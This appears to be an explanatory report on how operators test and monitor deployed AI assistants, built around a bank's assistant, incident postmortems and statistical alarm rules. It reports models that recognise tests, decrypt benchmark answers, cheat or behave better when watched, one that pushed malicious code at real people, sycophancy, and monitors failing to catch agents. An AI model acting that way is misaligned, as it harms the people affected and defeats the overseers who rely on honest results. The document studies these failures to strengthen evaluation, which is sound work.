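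OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

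OpenAI's account is not enough to judge whether its expert testers' unease should have stopped the launch, because it does not include how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, blocking every launch that made them uneasy would stop many good updates. Vague unease is weak evidence about whether an update meets a standard, but it is a good reason to look further. A few days of targeted testing might have shown OpenAI what the testers had noticed. Instead, the company weighed their comments against the A/B results in a single decision about whether to launch.

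Scores can also become unreliable when a model exploits the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained that way is no evidence of how well the model researches other questions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had a similar problem when it estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended on how METR counted cheating, and METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

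One remedy is to have outsiders examine the measures. In November 2026 Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce's staff would work at OpenAI and review how well its internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Another remedy is to claim only what the measure supports. OpenAI's A/B test supported the claim that users liked the new version in the short term. If the bank's assistant had high customer ratings, the bank could likewise claim only that customers liked it in the short term, since they would probably also give good ratings to an assistant that wrongly promised to refund their fees.

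### Do the system and its users stay the same?

Developers often replace models faster than anyone can study them. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) compares two OpenAI models released a week apart. The firm's "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly, fell from 60% to 54%. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, rose by 12 points. Because different abilities changed by different amounts, a bank that had spent the week testing the first model could not have worked out the second model's error rate from those tests.

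Smaller updates can matter as much. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many adjustments that staff had tested separately. OpenAI said that in the April update, changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model sycophantic. So even if the bank certifies a new prompt and a new set of documents separately, it cannot assume that they are safe together.

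The way people use a system can change too, even when the system does not. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone in a mental-health crisis than to someone who wants an advertising slogan. Old tests would have missed this added harm even if they had measured sycophancy, because they would have included too few of the riskier conversations. A correct answer can also become wrong, as when a bank changes a fee and nobody updates the document that its assistant reads.

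To deal with such changes, an operator can give each result an expiry date and list the events that require a new test. There is no settled schedule to copy, but the bank could start with something like this:

| Event | What is now in doubt | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt, tool or filter | The whole result, since the parts can interact | Runs its regression tests before release and reads a new random sample afterwards |
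| A corrected document | Answers that draw on the document | Tests that topic, and compares old and new answers on other topics |
| Mortgages exceed 11% of conversations | The overall error rate | Reweights the result and reads more mortgage conversations |
| A new language, product or group of customers | Whether the claim covers them | Leaves them out of the claim until they have their own sample |
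| An incident of a kind that nobody had considered | The definition of a serious error | Changes the definition and regrades stored transcripts |
| Three months with none of these | Whether something changed unnoticed | Reads a new random sample |

The 11% trigger comes from the test of version 42. If the true error rate on mortgages were 7.7%, the top of its confidence interval, the assistant would reach the 1% limit when mortgages made up 11% of conversations. They already made up 10% in the test, so a small increase would be enough. With the best estimate of 4%, the trigger would be about 22%.

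The expiry date limits the harm from changes that nobody noticed, and the bank can set it by deciding how much of that harm it would accept. Suppose the error rate rises to 2% the day after a test. Customers would encounter 1,000 serious errors a week, 500 more than the standard allows. If nothing else reveals the problem, a test every three months would allow about 6,500 extra errors before the next one. A monthly test would cut that to about 2,000 but require three times as much reading.

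The bank can keep using the assistant after a result expires, but it has to stop saying that the assistant meets the standard until it has new evidence. This matters in emergencies, because an engineer who finds a dangerous fault should be able to change the prompt that night, as OpenAI did, without waiting for a new certificate.

New evidence can also weaken a claim about a system that hasn't changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. The bank could likewise reopen its result when another bank reports a fault in a similar assistant.

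### Does the system behave in tests as it does in use?

Unlike most traditional software, a language model may infer from details in its input, such as an implausible customer or a suspiciously convenient password, that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Awareness of being tested is now common in language models. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that researchers have seen it in many models and many kinds of test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to OpenAI, reasoning about being tested increased while the company was training o3 and later models for greater capability, and this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment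 evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

But a model that says it suspects a test may not behave any differently. Suppose the bank's assistant suspects a test in 90% of test conversations and never in live use. If it makes serious errors in 0.5% of conversations when suspicious and 2% when not, its error rate will be 0.65% in testing and 2% in live use. If suspicion has no effect on its errors, the two rates will match even if it mentions being tested in every test conversation. The bank therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes the error rate, as well as how often the assistant is suspicious.

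A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, but evaluators can't isolate that effect by comparing transcripts where it voices suspicion with the rest. Strange cases are more likely to arouse suspicion, and they may also be harder. A model may also notice a test without saying so. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found voiced awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious, or it may just have voiced its suspicion less often.

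Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2 examines the model's internal states as well as what it says. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. This is stronger evidence than the model saying it suspects a test, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The choice could be anything from concealing a plan to pointing out that a file looks fake.

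Experiments can test for this effect by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. In another experiment, summarised by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic suppressed an internal signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that distinguished tests from conversations. The rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that awareness had been improving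 the model's results, though suppressing the signal could also have changed its behaviour in other ways.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable live situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and live situations was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of that purpose. So a model may fail a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, and an operator could reject a system that would have behaved well in use.

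Given these results, I don't think any standard adjustment could correct the bank's error rate for test awareness, because the effect differs between models and even its direction is uncertain.

Models' awareness of being evaluated also makes good results hard to explain. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the software of real people uninvolved in the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or this awareness.

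*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In live use, a model that mistakes real people for part of a test can behave as it would in the test.

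### Would testing on real conversations solve the problem?

If models recognize artificial cases as possible tests, testers can use real ones. In a replay, the tester removes the old model's last answer from a recorded conversation and has the new model write its own. The case then has the wording and history of live use, and no customer sees the new answer. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI's production evaluations, published in December 2025, showed "far lower" rates of test awareness than its ordinary pre-release tests. The production evaluations also revealed a fault in GPT-5.1 that came from training and that OpenAI called "calculator hacking". By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside prepared tests, live monitoring and adversarial audits.

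Replays help find failures before release and make tests more like real use, but they are weaker as certification. The recorded customer was replying to the old assistant, so the rest of the recording no longer fits once the new assistant answers differently. A tester can stop there, which misses errors that build up over several turns, or have another model play the customer, which makes the conversation partly artificial again. Agents are even harder to replay, because the bank cannot let a test send real payments and must imitate its payment system well enough that the agent doesn't suspect a test. Recordings also reflect last month's customers rather than today's, and they may include people's private financial details. Even if the assistant suspects a test less often during replays, the remaining suspicion could still matter if it occurs in the most dangerous cases.

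Monitoring live use removes more of the problem. If reviewers choose conversations at random after they have ended, the assistant cannot tell which ones will be read, so the sampled conversations should contain serious errors at the same rate as the others. This holds even if the assistant suspects that every conversation is a test, because customers then get the same behavior that reviewers see. A random sample therefore deals with both the first and last premises for the week in question.

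Evaluating live use depends on the other premises too. Reviewers whose guide left out sycophancy could have read every ChatGPT conversation in April 2025 without recording the failure. Evaluators must still assume that the week's result will hold for later versions and customers. Live evidence also comes after the harm. OpenAI needed two days of ordinary use to recognise a change that affected the whole service.

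Reviewers must also be able to spot a failure in the record. This is fairly easy with a wrong fee, but much harder with an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Operators often use another model to review such an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that let a monitor catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. If monitors miss a growing share of failures, the measured failure rate can fall while the true rate stays the same or rises.

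## How are failures found and diagnosed in live use?

Suppose a student asks the bank's assistant what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and the assistant answers that withdrawals are free. They were free last year, but the bank now charges £3 for each one. The student thanks the assistant, makes four withdrawals on holiday, and complains three weeks later about a £12 charge. The bank's staff now know of one failure, but they still have to work out why it happened, how many other customers got the same answer, and whether a repair has worked.

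### Collecting records and choosing what to read

The staff can do little without a full record of the conversation, which engineers call a trace. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, defines a trace as everything from the user's first query to the final response, including messages, retrieved documents and tool calls. If the assistant hands the customer over to a human, the trace should continue until someone has solved the problem, because many failures occur at the handover.

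The bank should also record which version of each component was running, since an engineer may have changed the prompt in the three weeks before the complaint arrived. When the assistant takes actions, staff need to know the result as well as what the assistant said. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. Someone has to check the database for the reservation to find out whether it did.

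Privacy rules can keep staff from reading the traces they need. When users reported in 2025 that answers from Anthropic's model Claude had got worse, the company's privacy controls limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults.

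From the traces they may read, the staff choose a targeted sample. Every way of choosing one overlooks something:

| Source of cases | What it overlooks | Would it have turned up the student's wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and bad ratings | Errors that customers do not notice or do not report | Yes, but three weeks late |
| Unusual conversations, such as very long or slow ones | Errors in short, ordinary conversations | No, because the exchange was short and polite |
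| Conversations that an automated judge flags | Errors that the judge cannot recognise | Only if the judge has this year's fees |
| A few conversations from each cluster of similar ones | Faults that the clustering does not separate | Perhaps, if student accounts form a cluster |
| Random conversations | Rare faults | If 300 customers a week get the wrong fee, 200 random conversations include at least one of them 70% of the time |

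hamel.dev recommends exploring widely at first, then relying more on specific signals as the team learns what to look for. Every batch should still contain some random conversations, in case there are failures that none of the signals describes.

Complaint counts also distort priorities. Suppose that in one week the wrong fee misleads 300 customers and 1 in 50 of them complains, while another fault locks 20 customers out of their accounts and half of them complain. The bank receives 6 complaints about the fee and 10 about the lockouts, although the fee error affects fifteen times as many people. The lockouts may still deserve the faster repair, but the bank should decide that from the harm and the number of people affected.

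### Failures that nobody reports

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users stay silent when a model fails. They had language models label failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled about 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those cases, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% of the failures were clearly visible, and 9% were mixed.

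Some silent users left. Others accepted a plausible answer to a slightly different question from the one they had asked, or a wrong answer stated with complete confidence. The student, for example, accepted a confident wrong answer and said thank you.

The 79% probably overstates how often users hide their dissatisfaction. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share was 50%. Language models assigned the labels. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of cases when classifying failures, but they could make the same mistakes.

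Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old one-message requests to see whether they would fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the invisibility is much less so, because no user saw the new answers or could have complained about them.

A customer may also stay silent because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small Apple language model that runs on the user's device and that outside developers can build into their apps. The model gave confident, invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that do not exist. It also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts.

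The auditors then compared 858 correct and 2,161 wrong answers that the model had given with high stated confidence. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and how specific the answer was, and trained a classifier to separate right from wrong. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The auditors studied one model and did not observe any users, so they cannot show how often people were misled. But the result suggests that reviewers who skim for answers that "look wrong" would do little better than chance with this model.

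Asking the same question several times worked much better. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers per question and had the system decline whenever the answers disagreed. On a set of 76 false-premise questions, this cut the rate of confidently made-up answers from 75% to about 3%. On factual questions, accuracy among the answers the system still gave rose from 43% to 83%, but it answered only 28% of the questions.

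The bank could use the same method to choose cases, by rerunning stored questions five times and reading those where the answers differ. That would find many invented answers. It would miss the student's wrong answer, because an assistant that reads last year's fee schedule will probably give the same wrong fee all five times. To find such errors, the bank needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as records of customers who asked about a fee and paid it within the next month.

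### Reading and grouping the conversations

Once the staff have a sample, someone who knows the bank's products reads each conversation in full and writes a plain note about what went wrong. For the student, the note might read: "Told customer that cash withdrawals abroad are free. Current fee is £3." The reviewer doesn't try to identify the cause yet. According to hamel.dev, reviewers write better notes and get through more conversations when they leave the diagnosis for later.

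Reviewers new to the work should note only the first failure in each conversation, because later ones often follow from it. If the assistant misidentifies the account in its second message, then gives the wrong balance in its fifth and the wrong advice in its eighth, the two later errors probably don't need separate fixes. Reviewers should also record problems the model didn't cause, such as a missing link.

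When the aim is to find failures, hamel.dev advises against writing a detailed marking guide before reading any conversations, though the bank does need one before it tests its 1% claim. Reviewers working through a list can overlook problems that it omits, and their idea of a good answer usually changes as they read. The bank's reviewers might realise only after twenty conversations that a correct answer about fees is useless if it leaves out the date the fee changes.

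The staff then sort the notes into kinds of failure. Suppose four reviewers have written "withdrawals abroad, wrong fee", "overdraft fee out of date", "said replacement card is free" and "wrong fee, joint account". The first three concern student accounts, so the staff group them as "outdated student fees" and keep the joint-account note separate for now. They count the conversations in each group to decide what to investigate first.

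A language model can help with the sorting and search for similar cases, but hamel.dev recommends that a person annotate at least 30 conversations before seeing its suggestions, because early suggestions can bias the person's judgement. The person then accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Reading also reveals cases where the grading is wrong and the system is right. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. According to Anthropic, a researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive set-up. The bank's reviewers would likewise record false failures if they used an old price list.

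### Tracing a failure to its cause

A wrong answer rarely shows which component caused it. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, compares three systems that all give wrong answers. One invents legal citations because nothing checks them, another quotes old regulations because its document index is out of date, and the third behaves differently because the supplier quietly updated the model. Each failure needs a different repair, often by a different team.

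The bank's engineers begin by looking for the simplest case that still fails. They drop the rest of the student's conversation and ask only, "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad with a student account?" The assistant gives the wrong fee in all ten attempts, so the earlier messages did not cause the error, and neither did an unlucky random draw. The engineers then check the components one at a time:

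| Component | What the engineers try | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Send the question to several servers | All return the same wrong fee |
| Filter | Switch the filters off in a test copy | The answer does not change |
| Tool | Query the bank's fee service directly | It returns £3, but the assistant never called it |
| Model and prompt | Give the assistant this year's fee schedule | It answers £3 in all ten attempts |
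| Retrieval | Look at the results of the document search | Last year's schedule comes first |

The old document is called "Student account fees" and the new one is called "Charges for personal customers", so anyone who mentions a student account gets the old one. The engineers could correct the answers about student fees by removing the old document. They could also change the prompt so that the assistant looks up every fee with the fee service, which would prevent the same error the next time somebody forgets to withdraw an old price list. A failure can have several causes, in that more than one change would prevent it, and the best repair may not be in the component that went wrong first.

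Real diagnoses are usually messier, because several faults can overlap. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model itself:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
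- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Together with other prompt changes, this reduced the quality of the code. The company withdrew the line four days later.

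Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither the company's tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and it had already passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

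The prompt line had also shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because users sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. This supports hamel.dev's advice to reduce each failure to its simplest form, since engineers can test very little from a complaint like "it feels worse".

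The earlier decline, in August and September 2025, came from the serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A change in how the company distributed traffic then made the problem worse, and InfoQ (2025) reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the worst hour. Meanwhile, a misconfigured server corrupted some outputs, and a compiler fault affected others. Some users had serious trouble while others noticed nothing, so their reports conflicted. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

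An engineer with only the text of these conversations could have spent weeks rewriting prompts. The bank can reduce that risk by storing the server and software version with every trace, so staff can check whether failures concentrate on particular machines.

### Failures that standard metrics miss

Many teams watch a few general measures and investigate when one falls. Mukund Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, argues that several common failures leave those measures unchanged. The paper describes seven kinds of failure, drawn from production systems that handle around a billion events a day, and assesses whether five standard measures would reveal each kind within one evaluation cycle.

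ROUGE and BERTScore compare a system's text with a reference answer. Accuracy and a related measure, AUC, summarise how often its decisions are right. AgentBench is a benchmark for agents, and MT-Bench is one for conversations of several turns. The examples in the table below apply Pandey's categories to the bank.

| Kind of failure | Example at the bank | Measures that give a partial or late signal |
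|---|---|---|
| An early error that later steps build on | The assistant picks the wrong one of two customers with the same name, and does everything else correctly for that person | Accuracy/AUC, AgentBench |
| A tool that returns old or incomplete data without an error | The fee service times out and the assistant uses stored fees | None |
| Outputs that narrow to a few patterns | More and more customers get the same stock answer | None |
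| Different decisions on the same request through different channels | The app approves a refund that the website refuses | MT-Bench |
| A correct decision with a wrong explanation | The assistant rightly blocks a payment but gives a false reason | None |
| Shortcuts under heavy load | On busy mornings the assistant skips the document search | Accuracy/AUC |
| A target that improves while the real goal suffers | Fewer customers ask for a human, because the assistant discourages them | None |

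The five measures missed four kinds of failure and gave only a weak or late signal of the other three. ROUGE and BERTScore detected none of the seven. The student's wrong answer resembles the failure in the second row. The document search returned a real bank document, in the right format and without an error message, so a dashboard of error rates would have shown no problem.

The examples are plausible, but the evidence for the table is thin. Pandey tested only four of the seven kinds, using synthetic records made to resemble production data. In the test of narrowing outputs, the number of output categories fell from 20 to 3 over five simulated weeks while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. Pandey designed the test to hold accuracy at that level, so it illustrates how outputs could narrow without a drop in accuracy, but doesn't show that this happens in real systems.

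Entropy, one of the proposed replacements, can also miss a failure. It measures how evenly a system spreads its outputs over categories, and it was 0.965 in the healthy first week. In the fourth week the system used only 8 categories, but entropy had risen to 0.973 because the outputs were spread evenly over those 8. Counting the categories would have revealed the problem.

Bajaj cites Pandey's study to support a broader claim that failures often leave every deployed measurement looking normal. Of the 36 public incidents Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent in this sense. The figure is not a rate for deployed systems in general, because incidents become public for many reasons and at least one of Bajaj's six classes of failure is silent by definition. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Bajaj discloses that Pandey was the second annotator of the incidents.

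Pandey's more useful suggestion is to compare signals that different teams hold. In one of the production cases, a customer-profile service began to time out and the system filled the gaps with stored values. The logs recorded no failures. Staff could find the fault only by noticing that wrong approvals rose when the service was slow. The bank could similarly check whether slow document searches are linked to customers phoning the next day.

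### Repairing the fault and keeping the test

Before the engineers remove the old fee schedule, they should find out how many customers it affected. They can search the stored traces for every conversation that retrieved it. If there were 300 a week, then about 900 customers got outdated information in the three weeks before the complaint, and the bank can write to them. Diagnosing the cause lets the staff find these customers without waiting for each of them to complain.

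Next, the engineers turn the student's question into a regression test. They add the related questions about overdrafts and replacement cards, and the same questions in Polish. They also need cases where the old answer is still right. If cash withdrawals in Britain remain free, the tests should catch a repair that makes the assistant quote £3 for those too. Anthropic learned this when it built tests for web search, which had to include both questions that Claude should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Tests of only one kind can produce a system that searches for almost everything.

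A single clean run is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the assistant's answers vary. If the repair only reduced the error from every attempt to one in five attempts, the assistant would still have an 80% chance of passing once and a 51% chance of passing three times in a row. The engineers would need to run the question 14 times to bring the chance of missing such a fault below 5%.

*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* turns these steps into a procedure called PSA-Eval. Staff mark a failure, make the smallest repair that could fix it, and rerun the original question along with similar questions and versions of it in other languages. They close the case only after at least three consecutive clean rounds with no new failures from the same source. The paper presents three rounds as a practical compromise and does not claim it is the best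 number.

PSA-Eval argues that evaluators of a deployed system should use failures, not scores, as their basic unit of analysis. A score rates one answer, while a failure record also includes the question, language, system version, reviewer's decision and later retest results, so staff can follow a fault from discovery to repair.

The pilot used a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution. It covered 27 groups of equivalent questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English, which gave 81 answers. An automated judge scored each answer out of 24, and the average was 23.15. But scores differed between languages in 14 of the 27 groups, and by at least 3 points in 5 of them. The largest gap was 9 points, between an English answer that scored 24 and a Cantonese one that scored 15.

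The judge itself had faults that did not show in the average. It put three of the four answers that scored below 20 in its "excellent" risk category. It also gave all 81 answers full marks for consistency across languages, because it received only one language at a time and had nothing to compare it with.

The pilot was small, and no human reviewers had confirmed the differences between languages. Some of the 14 gaps could be noise, since a judge whose scores vary by one point would produce many of them. The gaps were also calculated from scores, so they show only that an operator should compare scores within groups, not that failures should replace scores. The case for keeping failure records depends on their use in repair, and the pilot had not yet tested the cycle of repair and retest. The PSA-Eval paper explicitly does not claim that the method reduces risk.

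Regression tests accumulate and need maintenance. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start for a test set, and expects a regression set to pass nearly 100% of the time. hamel.dev suggests running expensive tests less often, or retiring them, once they always pass, unless the failures they catch would be very serious. A check of the foreign withdrawal fee is cheap, so the bank can run it after every change. A perfect pass rate shows only that known faults have not returned in the tested cases.

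### When to stop looking

The usual advice is for reviewers to read conversations until they find no new kinds of failure, a point qualitative researchers call saturation. hamel.dev recommends reading at least 100 conversations and continuing as long as the team is still learning.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts a number on how much is left to learn. Suppose the reviewers have collected 100 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then roughly 12 in 100, or 12%:

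chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen

This is because exactly 12 of the 100 failures were the only one of their kind, and each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99. The next failure has about the same 12-in-100 chance of being new to someone who has seen all 100.

The estimate is rough. If another 6 kinds of failure appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 3% to 21%. It is still better than relying on a run of failures with no new kinds. If each failure has a 12% chance of being a new kind, ten familiar ones in a row would still occur 28% of the time, and a tired reviewer might well conclude that the work was done.

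The bank can use this estimate to decide whether reviewers should keep reading or do other work. The 200 complaint conversations contained 60 failures, or one in about every 3.3 conversations. If the next failure has a 12% chance of being a new kind, reviewers can expect to find a new kind after about 28 more conversations, which is probably worth the effort. If they reach 400 failures and only 4 kinds have been seen just once, the chance falls to 1% and finding a new kind takes about 330 conversations. It would then make sense to stop or to look somewhere else.

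The estimate applies only to failures that arrive in the same way, which is why looking somewhere else matters. If all 100 came from complaints, the 12% is the chance that the next failure found through a complaint will be new. Faults that customers never notice do not enter the calculation. The estimate also does not account for harm, so the bank may want to keep reading about payments long after it stops reading about opening hours.

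How complete the search seems also depends on how finely the reviewers sort failures. If they group all wrong fees together, few kinds will appear only once and the search will seem nearly finished, but if they separate wrong fees by product, it will seem to have barely begun. One workable rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same repair would prevent both, though reviewers will then have to revise the groups as they diagnose more failures.

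Repairs also change the figure. Suppose the bank fixes the kinds of failure that made up 60 of the 100. The unseen kinds still occur as often, but they now account for about 12 of every 40 failures. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind therefore rises from about 12% to about 30%, even though the assistant has improved.

For the same reasons, the bank cannot work out its failure rate from a list of failures. The length of the list depends on how many conversations the staff read. If they read 200 complaint conversations in May and find failures in 60, then read 600 in June and find failures in 150, June's list is longer even though the share of conversations with failures fell from 30% to 25%. Neither percentage is the failure rate for the whole service, since both come from complaints.

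A long list with few new entries doesn't prove that few failures remain either. Even if complaints were a fair sample of all failures, the 12% would be a share of an unknown total. It would mean about 48 failures a week of kinds nobody has seen in a service with 400 weekly failures, and about 480 in a service with 4,000, yet the reviewers' list could look the same in both cases.

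## How soon can monitoring notice that quality has fallen?

To notice a decline, the bank has to measure the same thing in the same way repeatedly, because a growing list of failures does not show that an assistant is getting worse. Suppose reviewers grade 300 random conversations every week. The true serious-error rate has been 1% for months, and then a change to the document search doubles it, adding 500 serious errors a week.

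A rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% may not be obvious from the weekly count, because the count varies by chance. At 1%, reviewers expect 3 serious errors in 300 conversations, but they will find 5 or more in almost one week in five. At 2%, they expect 6 but will find 3 or fewer in about one week in seven.

### Choosing when to sound the alarm

The simplest rule is to sound an alarm whenever the count reaches a fixed number. Lowering that number catches real problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Statisticians compare such rules by their average run length, which JMP, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before a chart first signals. The average run length should be long while quality is steady and short after it falls.

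If the bank raises an alarm at eight errors, the chance of an alarm in any week is 1.15% while the true error rate is 1%. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore 1/0.0115, or about 87 weeks. After the error rate doubles, the weekly chance rises to about 25% and the average wait falls to about four weeks. Customers encounter about 2,000 extra serious errors in that time. There is a one-in-ten chance that the alarm will take more than eight weeks.

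| Errors in 300 that sound the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 7 | 31 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 8 | 87 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| 9 | 5 years | 6.6 weeks |
| 10 | 19 years | 12 weeks |

An alarm set at six would catch the doubling soonest but would also give about four false alarms a year. If the error rate doubles once a year, about four in five alarms will be false, and engineers who have chased several nonexistent faults may be slow to respond to a real one.

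The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the assistant meets its standard. If the true rate were 1.5%, the alarm at eight would take 12 weeks on average to sound, and about 31% of 13-week quarters would pass without one.

A larger sample makes false alarms rarer and detection faster. With 3,000 conversations a week, the reviewers expect 30 errors at a 1% error rate. An alarm set at 44 errors would sound falsely about once in 106 weeks. It would catch a doubling of the error rate in the first week 98.7% of the time, and a rise to 1.5% in less than two weeks on average. But the reviewers would have to read ten times as many conversations every week, even when nothing is wrong.

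### Adding up small excesses

A fixed threshold ignores what happened in earlier weeks. Counts of 5, 7, 3, 6 and 7 would never set off an alarm at eight, although they add up to 28 errors where the reviewers expected 15. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running score of the excess. Each week the bank adds the errors found, subtracts 4, and resets the score to zero if it has become negative:

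score = max(0, last week's score + errors found − 4)

The bank sounds the alarm when the score reaches 6, which in this example happens in the fifth week:

| Week | Errors found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |

At a 1% error rate the reviewers find 3 errors a week on average, so subtracting 4 keeps the score near zero. At 2% they find 6, and the score climbs by about 2 a week. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, advises subtracting a value halfway between the normal level and the level the chart is meant to catch. For the bank that is 4.5, and 4 is a convenient whole number close to it.

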